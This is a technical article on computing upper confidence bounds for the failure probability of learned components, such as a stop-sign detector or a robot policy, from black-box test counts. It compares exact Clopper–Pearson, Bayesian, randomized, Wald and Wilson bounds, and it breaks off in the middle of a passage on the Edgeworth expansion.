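# Upper Confidence Bounds on the Failure Rate of Learned Components from Black-Box Tests

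## What is measured when a learned component is tested as a black box?

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and language models are examples. Engineers who want to know how often such a component fails can run it on a sample of inputs and count the failures. From that count, they can calculate an upper confidence bound and claim, with a stated confidence, that the component will fail on no more than a certain share of the inputs it meets in use. The mathematics goes back to eighteenth-century work on drawing balls from urns, and safety engineers have long applied the method to conventional software, especially the software that shuts down nuclear reactors.

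In a black-box test, the tester examines only the component's inputs and outputs, not its code, weights or architecture. The same procedure therefore works for a neural network and a hand-written program, and requires no theory of how either works. The test gives a count of failures, but it does not show why an input failed or which other inputs would fail for the same reason.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a detector that decides whether a camera image contains a stop sign. A car relies on the answer to stop at intersections. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 images that each show a stop sign, none of them from the training data, and runs the detector once on each. If it misses 0, 5 or 50 signs, the observed failure rate is 0, 0.5% or 5%. What can the tester conclude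 from that rate about the detector on the road?

### Failure, profile and test set

A failure is an output that breaks the stated requirement for its input. Someone must write the requirement down before the test, precisely enough that every output either passes or fails. For example, if a detector outputs "stop sign, 55% sure", there must be a rule for whether that counts as a detection or a miss.

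The requirement can be narrower than "the output is correct". Kläs and colleagues count a failure only when the detector misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong, because that error could send the car across the intersection. They don't count false alarms, where the detector reports a sign that isn't there, so their test needs only images with stop signs. A tester who cares about false alarms has to estimate their probability separately, using images without stop signs.

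The operating conditions are the inputs the component receives in use and the circumstances around them, such as the roads, the weather, the camera and the hour of the day. The operational profile is the probability distribution of inputs under those conditions. Engineers often write it as shares of classes, such as 90% daylight and 10% night. The test set is the set of inputs on which the tester runs the component. It is a representative sample if the tester drew its inputs from the operational profile.

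The quantity of interest is the failure probability, p, which is the chance that the component fails on an input drawn at random from operation.

### Why a deterministic component has a failure probability

An old objection to giving software a failure probability is that software does not wear out. A trained network with fixed weights always returns the same output for the same input, so on any one image the detector either always fails or never does. Kläs and colleagues note that existing safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software because it fails systematically rather than at random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes the same practice in aviation, where the prevailing guidelines for airborne software are deliberately written without failure probabilities and call instead for a rigorous development process.

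The objection is right about the component but does not account for the inputs. Nobody knows which street scene the camera will capture next. The detector fails on some scenes, and whether the car encounters one is a matter of chance. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) explain in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that the reliability of software is determined by the probability that normal operation hits a defective region of the input space.

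Pai gives the idea an exact form. Let F(x) equal 1 if the component fails on input x and 0 if it does not, and let Pr(x) be the probability of x in operation. Then

p = Σ F(x) · Pr(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. (For inputs that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) In words, p is the total probability of all the inputs on which the component fails.

This formula includes the operational profile, so p depends on both the component and how it is used. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of signs by day and 4% at night. With a profile of 90% day and 10% night, p is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.0049. For a delivery fleet that does half its driving at night, p is 0.0205 with the same weights.

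Machine-learning researchers know the failure probability as a form of generalization error, which is a model's average loss over the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs. The loss scores how bad each output is. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Pai proves that for binary classification under zero-one loss, the generalization error equals the failure probability. The average loss is the sum of F(x) weighted by the probability of each input and its correct output. Summing over the correct outputs first leaves the sum of F(x) · Pr(x) over all inputs, which is the definition above. The same proof works for more than two classes, as long as each output is either right or wrong and the input determines the correct output. The error rate that developers routinely report on held-out data is therefore an estimate of p, provided that the data are representative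 and "error" in their report means the same as "failure" in the requirement.

*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) reaches the same conclusion with an urn. Each time the program runs in operation, a ball goes into the urn with the input written on it. The ball is white if the program did what its specification required and black if it did not. Inputs that occur often are on many balls. Someone then repeatedly draws a ball at random, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs. The balls never change colour, just as the program never changes its answer to a given input, but each draw has a fixed chance of being black. The draws therefore form a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with two outcomes and a constant probability.

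The standard tables for software testing hold for any operational profile, as long as the test draws its inputs from that profile. Every ball in the urn has the same chance of selection, but the inputs written on the balls can have any distribution. Ladkin wrote partly to correct a reliability expert who had claimed that the tables hold only if all inputs are equally likely.

Some learned components behave randomly. A language model often picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. For such components, F(x) is the probability of failure on x, a number between 0 and 1, and the formula for p does not change.

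### How the failure count varies

Suppose the tester draws n inputs independently from the operational profile and scores each one 1 if the component fails on it and 0 if it succeeds. Each score has mean p, the failure rate. Since a score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p).

The failure count K is the sum of n such scores. Means add, so K has mean np. Variances of independent quantities add as well, so K has variance np(1 − p). The full distribution takes one more step. A particular sequence with k failures and n − k successes has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and there are C(n, k) ways to place k failures among n tests. Hence

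P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which is the binomial distribution.

The observed failure rate is the failure count divided by n. Its mean is p, and its standard deviation, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error measures the typical size of the sampling error, which is the gap between the observed rate and p due to random sampling. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

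Nobody knows p, so testers usually put the observed rate in its place and work with an estimated standard error. For the stop-sign detector this gives:

| Misses in 1,000 images | Observed rate | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.22 percentage points |
| 50 | 5% | 0.69 percentage points |

The detector with 50 misses has the larger standard error, but its failure rate is known much more precisely relative to its size. Its standard error is about 14% of the rate, compared with 45% for the detector with 5 misses. This larger relative error makes rare failures hard to measure. The standard error of zero in the top row is clearly wrong, because it would mean that 1,000 images had determined the failure rate exactly.

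All of this assumes independent draws, but successive video frames are not independent. Pai gives the example of a network that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. Each sign appears in 12 successive images, and the system confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. Pai uses the binomial distribution to derive the requirement that the network miss a sign in a single image with probability at most 0.1. But he warns against using the binomial distribution to verify that the network meets this requirement, because successive images from one camera resemble each other. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next.

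### Why the observed rate is not enough

A detector that misses 5 signs in a test of 1,000 images may still have a true failure probability above 0.5%. Under the binomial distribution, a detector with a true failure probability of exactly 0.5% has fewer than 5 misses in 44% of such tests, so its observed failure rate is lower than its true one. A detector with a failure probability of 1% still has 5 misses or fewer in about one test out of fifteen.

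The failure probability can be above zero even after a test with no failures, although Bishop and Povyakalo point out that zero is then the maximum-likelihood estimate. A detector with p = 0.1% has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 images without a miss. A car that uses this detector and passes ten stop signs a day would miss one about every hundred days.

A safety claim says that p does not exceed some ceiling, so the reported number needs a margin on the high side only. Overstating p means the developer may have paid for more testing than necessary, but understating it means the car runs stop signs more often than the tester reported. An upper confidence bound is a number computed from the test that is at least p with a stated confidence, such as 95% or 99%. This confidence level is the share of repeated tests in which the procedure would give a bound at or above the true value.

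The margin can be large. Kläs and colleagues set a ceiling of 0.002 for their detector's failure rate and require 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 images, a failure rate of exactly 0.002 would mean 200 misses on average, but their detector passes only if it has fewer than 149.

### The conditions in IEC 61508

The method came to learned components from the statistical testing of ordinary software. Ladkin traces the treatment of software failure as a Bernoulli process through more than forty years of software engineering. Nuclear engineers adopted the method early because a reactor protection system has one clear job, to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong, and is rarely needed. Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen (1997) addressed the problem for such systems in *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems*, a report for Finland's nuclear regulator. At Sizewell B, a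 British power station, testers put the final version of the protection software through 5,000 simulated demands, where a demand is an event that calls on the system to act. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the aim was to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands at 99% confidence, the level the British regulator recommends. The probability of failure on demand is the same quantity as p, with a demand as the input.

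IEC 61508, the general standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission for the functional safety of electronic systems, recommends statistical testing and attaches conditions to it. For systems that act on demand there are five, which Bishop and Povyakalo list:

1. The test data have the same distribution as the demands in operation. Otherwise the count estimates the failure probability for some other use.
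2. Test runs are statistically independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure. Otherwise 1,000 runs may hold the information of far fewer.
3. An adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs. A failure that nobody notices makes the component look safer.
4. There are more than 100 test cases. The usual shortcut formula for the bound is inaccurate when tests are few, which is probably the reason for the figure.
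5. No failure occurs during the test. The standard's formula covers only a count of zero.

A reactor protection system comes close to meeting all these conditions. Engineers can identify the events that trigger a demand, such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure, and estimate how often each occurs. The software normally resets after every shutdown, so each run starts from the same state. The correct output is also easy to determine, since every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown.

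Other software can carry something over from one run to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, repeat an observation that the Linux kernel leaves some memory unchanged at start-up to seed its random-number generator. They also say that assessors often meet developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off a safety level. Ladkin and Littlewood think this generally does not work, because the conditions that the calculation assumes did not hold when the records were made.

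For the stop-sign detector, the distribution of street scenes is much harder to specify than a list of reactor faults. Independence depends on how the tester collected the images. Failure detection relies on a person's label for each image, and labels can be wrong. In Ladkin's extreme example of bad detection, a blind observer draws balls from an urn that holds only white ones, guesses their colours, and reports about half of them black, so the record reflects the observer's guesses rather than the urn's contents.

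The standard is under revision. Edition 2, from 2010, is still the published one, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for edition 3. The draft of the part on techniques, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), renames the annex on statistical evaluation and adds a section on when operating history is a good guide to future use, but its tables still count failure-free observations.

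That last requirement suits a protection system, where, as Bishop and Povyakalo explain, engineers who see a failure correct the software and restart the test. It suits a learned component poorly, because few image classifiers get through a long test without an error, and developers usually cannot repair a single error without retraining the model, which also changes its behaviour on other inputs. The binomial distribution gives a probability for every number of failures from 0 to n, so it still applies to a detector with 5 or 50 misses in 1,000 images, which the standard's formula does not cover.

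## How does a count of failures become an upper confidence bound?

The binomial distribution gives the probability of each failure count for a given p. A tester has the count and wants to know p, so the tester discards the values of p under which a count that low would be too unlikely.

Take the detector that missed 5 signs in 1,000 images:

| Candidate failure probability | Chance of 5 or fewer misses |
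|---|---|
| 0.5% | 62% |
| 0.8% | 19% |
| 1.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.048% | 5.0% |
| 1.5% | 0.3% |

The chance falls as the candidate rises, since a worse detector is less likely to do this well. A tester who wants 95% confidence sets α to 0.05 and discards every candidate for which the chance is below 5%. The largest candidate left is 1.048%, which is the upper confidence bound. The same steps give 0.30% for a detector with no misses and 6.29% for one with 50.

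In general, for k failures in n cases, the bound is the value u that solves

Σ C(n, i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to i = k. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, introduced limits of this kind and supplied charts for reading them off. Statisticians call u the Clopper–Pearson bound, or the exact bound, because it comes from the binomial distribution itself and not from an approximation. If all n cases fail, the bound is 1.

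We can now compute u without the charts. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives u as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. (Beta distributions are a family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1.) To see the connection, draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and count each number below p as a failure. The number of failures is then binomial. There are k or fewer failures exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest number is at least p, and that number has this beta distribution. In Python's SciPy library, beta.ppf(0.95, 6, 995) returns 0.01048, the bound for 5 misses in 1,000.

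### Why coverage is never below the stated level

The bound falls below the true p in at most a share α of tests, whatever p is. Suppose the true value is 1%. Four misses in 1,000 images give a bound of 0.91%, which is too low, and five give 1.05%, which is high enough. The bound is therefore wrong only when the detector misses four or fewer images. This happens in 2.9% of tests, so coverage is 97.1%.

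Whatever the true p is, the bound is too low only if the tester discarded that p, and the tester discards it only if the chance of the observed count or a lower one is below α. Let c be the largest count for which this holds. The bound is then too low only if the test ends with c or fewer failures, and the chance of that is below α.

Many programs report a two-sided interval by default, with α/2 at each end. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound, so for no failures in 1,000 tests it is 0.37% instead of 0.30%. Either bound is legitimate, but the tester has to choose before seeing the result. A tester who normally reports two-sided intervals but switches to the one-sided bound after a test without failures has coverage of about 94% when p is just above 0.30%. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, returned to an earlier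 algorithm in 2007 because a special rule added in 2004 could push coverage below 95%.

### Tests without failures

With no failures, only one term of the sum remains, and the equation becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = α. Its solution is

u = 1 − α^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − u) = ln α. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so

u ≈ ln(1/α)/n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is 2.996, which gives the "rule of three": after n cases without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/n. For 1,000 images the rule gives 0.300%, and the exact value is 0.299%. The approximation is conservative because it is always slightly above the exact bound. The numerator is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. If the Sizewell B software had handled all 5,000 simulated demands correctly, the bound at 99% confidence would have been about 0.092%, just under the one failure per 1,000 demands that the testers wanted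 to claim.

At 95% confidence and for small p, the bound is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. One miss in 1,000 images therefore raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%.

### The pass mark in the stop-sign example

A tester can check a claim against a ceiling without solving for u. The tester sets p equal to the ceiling and calculates the probability of getting at most the observed number of failures. If that probability is at most α, then u is at or below the ceiling.

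Kläs and colleagues require a failure rate of at most 0.002 with 99.99% confidence, so α is 0.0001. If the failure rate p is exactly 0.002, the probability of 149 or fewer misses in 100,000 images is 0.0000955, which is below α, and the probability of 150 or fewer is 0.00013, which is above it. A detector with 149 misses therefore passes, with an upper bound of about 0.001998, and one with 150 fails, with a bound of about 0.00201. Kläs and colleagues give a limit of "less than 149", which is one miss stricter than the exact limit.

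At this pass mark, the observed rate has to be about a quarter below the ceiling, mostly because the confidence level is very high. At 95% confidence, the same test would allow 176 misses.

### What the confidence level means

The confidence level refers to the share of repeated tests in which the bound would lie above the failure probability p. The value of p is fixed, while the bound varies with the images drawn for each test. After a single test, the bound is either above p or below it, so the confidence level is not the probability that p lies below that particular bound.

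The 95% in "at most 0.30%, with 95% confidence" is the minimum probability, before testing, that the procedure will give a bound no lower than p. Once a test has given a bound of 0.30%, the probability that p is at most 0.30% can be much lower than 95%. Suppose that 99 of every 100 detectors from a supplier have a failure probability of 0.4%, and the remaining one has 0.1%. A customer picks one at random and it processes 1,000 images without a miss, so the bound is 0.30%. A detector with p = 0.1% passes such a test 37% of the time, and one with p = 0.4% passes only 1.8% of the time. But because the worse detectors are 99 times as common, the probability that the customer has a detector with p below 0.30% is only 17%. The confidence statement is still correct, because a detector with p = 0.4% gets a bound this low in only 1.8% of tests, which is within the 5% allowed.

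To get a probability for p itself, the customer needed to know how common each kind of detector was. This information is the prior, a probability distribution for p before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the test result to give the posterior, the distribution for p after the test. A 95% Bayesian upper bound is the value that p is below with 95% posterior probability.

Beta distributions are convenient priors here. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the posterior after k failures in n cases is a beta distribution with parameters k + a and n − k + b. When nobody has good information about p, statisticians often use one of two standard priors. The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, puts more weight near 0 and 1. For the running example they give these 95% upper bounds:

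| Misses in 1,000 images | Clopper–Pearson | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.19% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| 50 | 6.29% | 6.28% | 6.23% |

With the uniform prior and no failures, the posterior probability that p exceeds u is (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹. The bound is therefore 1 − α^(1/(n+1)), which is the exact method's bound for n + 1 successful cases and is again about 3.0/n. With the Jeffreys prior, 2np has approximately the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The 95% point of that distribution is 1.96², or 3.84, and dividing it by 2n gives a bound of about 1.9/n.

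Using the Jeffreys prior instead of the uniform prior cuts the bound by more than a third when there are no failures, but hardly changes it when there are 50. The uniform prior gives only a 1% probability that p is below 1%, which seems very pessimistic for a detector that its developer considers ready for a safety test. The Jeffreys prior gives 6.4%. Neither number comes from evidence about the detector. One way around this problem is conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the worst prior that agrees with a few stated beliefs.

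A Bayesian bound need not have 95% coverage in repeated tests. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) reviewed intervals for proportions and found that the Jeffreys interval performs well for most values of p, but that its upper limit after zero failures is too small. If p is just above 0.19%, a test of 1,000 images has no misses about 15% of the time. The one-sided Jeffreys bound is too low each time this happens, so its coverage falls to about 85%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta fix this by replacing the Jeffreys limit at zero failures with the exact one.

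### Why the exact bound is conservative

The exact bound usually has more coverage than the stated level because the number of failures is a whole number. In a test of 1,000 images at a stated 95%, coverage is 100% for any p below 0.299%, since even a test with no failures gives a bound above p. Just past 0.299%, coverage drops to 95% because a test with no failures now gives a bound below p. As p increases further, such tests become rarer and coverage climbs to 99.1%. At 0.47%, a test with one failure also starts to give a bound below p, and coverage drops back to 95%. These swings get smaller as p increases, and around p = 6% coverage stays between 95% and a little over 96%.

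Brown and colleagues consider this wasteful, and prefer intervals with coverage close to 95% on average, even if it is sometimes lower. Thulin found that the exact two-sided interval is longer than the Jeffreys interval by very nearly 1/n on average, whatever the values of p and α, or 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 images. He also notes that some regulators require exact intervals, and that an exact method makes sense here because the binomial model, unlike most statistical models, can describe the data accurately. An exact method seems right for a safety claim, since the excess coverage requires only some extra testing.

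The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the smallest that keeps the guarantee, as long as the bound depends only on the count and does not decrease when failures increase. Suppose a tester reports 1.00% instead of 1.05% after 5 misses, and never reports a higher bound for fewer misses. For a detector with p = 1.02%, every count from 0 to 5 then gives a bound below p, and these counts occur in 5.9% of tests. The same argument works for any reduction at any count below n.

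### The randomized bound

We can avoid this excess by letting the bound depend on something besides the count. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) revived a bound that statisticians have long known but rarely use. They were testing robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations, which researchers often evaluate in fewer than 50 trials. The excess is large with so few trials.

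Their method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. For an upper bound on failures, this means that the tester draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and solves

P(K < k) + (1 − U) · P(K = k) = α

for p. If U is 0, the result is the Clopper–Pearson bound. As U approaches 1, the result moves down to the Clopper–Pearson bound for one failure fewer. The random draw fills the gaps between whole-number counts, so for any p strictly between 0 and 1 the coverage is exactly 1 − α. Statistical theory also shows that the bound is "uniformly most accurate": for any value above the true p, no other bound with the same confidence level has a lower chance of reaching it.

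Vincent and colleagues checked the bound on five simulated tasks, computing 100 bounds per task from 40 trials each. At a stated confidence of 95%, the share of bounds that held ranged from 90% to 97% across tasks. With this many bounds, chance alone moves each percentage by about two points either way, so the agreement is reasonable, although the task at 90% is somewhat low.

The drawback is that the same data can give different bounds. For 5 misses in 1,000 images, the randomized bound can be anywhere from 0.91% to 1.05%. In one experiment by Vincent and colleagues, a robot had to pour ice from a red cup while another red object was in view, and it succeeded in 4 of 50 trials. They report a lower bound of 3.5% on its success probability. The exact method gives 2.8%, and another random draw could have given almost 4.0%.

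If a test has no failures and U is above 0.95, the equation has no solution and the 95% bound on the failure probability is zero. This has to happen sometimes, because when p is tiny, almost every test ends without a failure, and the bound can be too low in 5% of tests only if it is zero in about 5% of them. An assessor is unlikely to accept a random draw unrelated to the detector as grounds for claiming that the detector never fails. A developer could also repeat the draw until the result looked good, unless someone fixed it in advance.

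### Conformal prediction

Some researchers have tried to get failure bounds from conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single answer with a set that contains the right answer with a stated probability. In a version called training-conditional conformal prediction, the user chooses an error level E and a count J, then collects N calibration runs. The method guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that the set will contain the outcome of a new run with probability at least 1 − E. Here δ is the chance of J or fewer failures in N runs when the failure probability is E.

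This is the same binomial tail as in the Clopper–Pearson bound. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager claimed in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2024) that the method reduces to Clopper–Pearson when each run either passes or fails. Coppola and Mazo reject that claim in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) and argue that the theorem gives no confidence interval for a failure probability.

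Their counterexample has two calibration runs. If both fail, the predicted set is "safe or unsafe", which is always right. Otherwise, it is "safe". With E = 0.98 and J = 1, the confidence is 0.98², or 96%. If the true failure probability p is 0.99, the prediction "safe" is right only 1% of the time, less than the required 2%. But both calibration runs fail in 98% of cases, and the set "safe or unsafe" then meets the requirement. The theorem therefore holds, even though the statement that p lies between 0 and 0.98 is false in every test.

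The shared arithmetic does support a narrower claim. Suppose a tester fixes E and J in advance, claims that p is at most E if J or fewer runs fail, and claims nothing otherwise. If p is above E, the tester makes this false claim in at most a fraction δ of tests. The pass mark of 149 misses works this way, and repeating the check for every possible E gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. The disagreement is therefore more about which statement the theorem proves than about the numbers. Coppola and Mazo recommend the standard binomial methods for safety claims, and leave open whether some other form of conformal prediction could support them.

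### An application to reinforcement learning

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact bound to decide whether a customer should accept a vendor's control policy. A policy is the learned rule a system uses to choose its actions, and in reinforcement learning it comes from trial and error. The vendor keeps the policy's inner workings secret, so the customer has to test it as a black box.

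GS and colleagues trained four policies for each of three simulated robots, using a different learning algorithm for each of the four. They ran every policy for 10,000 episodes in each test setting. An episode is a failure if the robot does not complete its task or if it exceeds a safety budget. Both conditions matter because one policy for the ant-like robot failed at its task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

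A policy passes if the upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%. In the setting without noise, two of the twelve policies passed. Another policy, for a simulated car, had an observed failure rate of 4.6% but a bound of 5.1%, so it did not pass.

The car policy's result depended on how many bounds the testers calculated. GS and colleagues wanted 90% confidence that a policy's bounds would all hold at once across nine combinations of sensor and action noise. They used the Bonferroni correction, which gives each bound one ninth of the permitted 10% error, so each has a confidence level of about 98.9%. The chance that at least one bound is too low cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it stays within 10%. If they had tested the car policy only in the noise-free setting, at 90% confidence, the bound would have been 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

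GS and colleagues also calculate that showing a failure probability of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes at least 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. They suggest that a tester could save effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible, but this conflicts with the assumption that the tester fixes n beforehand. Vincent and colleagues note that the bound is invalid if, for example, the tester runs trials until enough of them succeed.

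Suppose a tester stops and accepts the policy if there are no failures after 45 episodes, and otherwise continues to 77, 105 and 132, accepting it at the first check where the failure count is low enough. A policy with a failure probability of exactly 5% passes the first check 9.9% of the time, which is within the permitted 10%. But it passes at least one of the four checks about 20% of the time, so the real confidence is about 80%, not 90%. Testers who want to stop early need a method that allows for repeated checks, such as the confidence sequences that Vincent and colleagues recommend, which remain valid whenever the tester stops.

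## When is the normal approximation good enough?

Once a test has more than a failure or two, solving for the exact bound takes a computer or a chart. Introductory textbooks teach a shortcut, adding a fixed number of standard errors to the observed failure rate, which requires nothing harder than a square root. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that when researchers report error bars for language models at all, they mostly calculate them this way. This shortcut works well when a test produces many failures, but safety tests usually produce few.

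### The Wald bound

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities with the same distribution and a finite variance is approximately normal, which means that its distribution follows the familiar bell curve. The failure count is such a sum. Write p̂ for the observed failure rate. Its mean is p and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so

Z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

has approximately a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let z be the number for which a standard normal variable falls below −z with probability α. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. With probability of about 1 − α, the observed rate is then at most z standard errors below p, which is the same as

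p ≤ p̂ + z · √(p(1 − p)/n).

The unknown p also appears under the root. The textbook method puts the observed rate in its place and arrives at the Wald bound:

u = p̂ + z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For the detector with 5 misses in 1,000 images, this is 0.5% plus 1.645 times 0.223%, or 0.87%. The exact bound is 1.05%.

The derivation replaces a whole-number count with a smooth curve and the true standard error with an estimate. Most of the error comes from the estimated standard error. At a candidate failure probability of 1%, for example, the true standard error is 0.315 percentage points, so an observed rate of 0.5% lies 1.59 standard errors below the candidate. The normal curve gives a 5.6% chance of a rate that low, slightly below the binomial distribution's 6.6%. With the estimated standard error of 0.223 points, the same gap becomes 2.24 standard errors and the chance drops to 1.2%. The Wald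 method therefore rejects a candidate that the exact method keeps.

When a test finds no misses, the estimated standard error is zero, so the Wald upper bound is zero at every confidence level. A detector with p = 0.1% would have no misses in 37% of tests on 1,000 images, and the bound would then wrongly imply that the detector is perfect.

### The Wilson bound

Edwin Wilson proposed the remedy in 1927. It leaves p under the root and solves for it. The bound is the largest p for which the observed rate is no more than z standard errors too low, with the standard error calculated at that p. Squaring both sides of p − p̂ = z · √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a quadratic equation in p. For k failures, its larger root is

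u = [k + z²/2 + z · √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²).

This is the Wilson bound, or score bound. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains the midpoint of the two-sided interval as the observed rate after adding z²/2 failures and z²/2 successes to the data. With z = 1.645, that is 1.35 of each. The added failures keep the bound above zero when the test has no failures, in which case it equals z²/(n + z²).

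The 95% upper bounds for the running example are below. The number in brackets is the confidence level at which the exact method would give the same value.

| Misses in 1,000 images | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% (0%) | 0.27% (93.3%) | 0.30% (95%) |
| 5 | 0.87% (86.4%) | 1.02% (94.2%) | 1.05% (95%) |
| 50 | 6.13% (92.6%) | 6.26% (94.6%) | 6.29% (95%) |

A tester who reports the Wald value for 5 misses claims 95% confidence but has about 86%. If p is exactly equal to that value, 0.87%, a test produces 5 or fewer misses 13.6% of the time, almost three times the permitted 5%.

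Measured in failures, the gap between the Wald bound and the exact bound hardly depends on the number of images. Thulin derived a large-sample formula for the exact bound. When failures are rare, it amounts to the Wald bound plus (z² + 2)/(3n). At 95% confidence the extra term is about 1.6/n, so the Wald bound is short by roughly one and a half failures. In the example, it is short by 1.8 failures after 5 misses and by 1.5 after 50. The shortfall is a large part of the margin after 5 misses but a small part after 50.

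A continuity correction can repair the other approximation too, by treating a count of 5 as 5.5 when comparing it with the smooth curve. The corrected Wilson bound is 1.09% for 5 misses and 0.36% for none. Both are above the exact values, so the corrected bound is safe here but looser than necessary.

The order of the last two columns also depends on the confidence level. After a test without failures, the Wilson bound is about z²/n and the exact bound is about ln(1/α)/n. The numerators are 2.7 and 3.0 at 95% confidence, 5.4 and 4.6 at 99%, and 13.8 and 9.2 at 99.99%. For such tests, the Wilson bound is more conservative than the exact bound above about 97% confidence.

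### Sudden drops in coverage

The normal approximation does not improve steadily as the sample grows, although students usually learn that it does. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the two-sided 95% Wald interval directly from the binomial distribution. For p = 0.005, coverage climbs slowly to 0.945 at n = 591, then drops to 0.792 with one more test case.

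The drop comes from tests with exactly one failure. One failure gives an upper limit of 0.5006% in 591 cases, just above the true value, but 0.4997% in 592 cases, just below it. About 15% of tests of this size have exactly one failure, and their intervals now all miss the true value. Coverage recovers to 0.948 at n = 953, then falls to 0.852 at n = 954 because the intervals from tests with two failures now miss as well. Adding cases can therefore produce a worse interval.

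The normal approximation can also be inaccurate when failures are not rare. For p = 0.5, where the binomial distribution is symmetric, coverage is 95.1% with 17 cases but 91.9% with 40. With 20 cases, the 99% interval does not reach 99% coverage for any p, and its average coverage is 88.3%.

Textbook authors know that the approximation can fail and attach conditions to it. Brown and colleagues collected these conditions from 11 popular texts:

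- np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5 (or 10);
- np(1 − p) is at least 5 (or 10);
- the observed numbers of failures and successes are both at least 5 (or 10);
- the observed rate plus or minus three standard errors includes neither 0 nor 1;
- n is "quite large";
- n is at least 50, unless p is very small.

A tester can't check the first two conditions because they depend on the unknown p. The third and fourth use only the data, but coverage is calculated over all possible test results, including those that fail the condition. Using the Wald interval only after seeing enough failures is a different procedure from always using it, and its coverage also depends on what the tester does in the remaining cases. The last two conditions either ignore how rare failures are or account for it too vaguely to be useful.

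Even when the first condition holds, it guarantees only poor coverage. Brown and colleagues examine how low coverage can fall as n grows while np stays at or above the threshold. One table in their paper gives upper bounds on this minimum of 0.875 for a threshold of 5 and 0.926 for a threshold of 10, and they later give the minima themselves as 0.870 and 0.905. The corresponding minima for the Wilson interval are 0.936 and 0.938. Its coverage also fluctuates, as it must for any method without a random draw, but it stays close to the stated level.

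### Why skewness matters more for an upper bound

These figures are for two-sided intervals, but a safety claim needs only an upper bound. The normal approximation does worse there.

The distribution of a rare count is lopsided. If a tester expects 5 failures, the count can be at most 5 too low, but it can be 8 or 10 too high. Skewness, the usual measure of this asymmetry, is zero for a symmetric distribution and equals (1 − 2p)/√(np(1 − p)) for the failure count. For small p it is about 1/√(np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures. In a test of 1,000 images, the skewness is 0.44 for p = 0.5% and 0.13 for p = 5%.

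The Edgeworth expansion is a standard way to correct the normal curve for skewness. Leaving aside the jumps between whole numbers, its first correction is

P(Z ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + (skewness/6) · (1 − x²) · φ(x),

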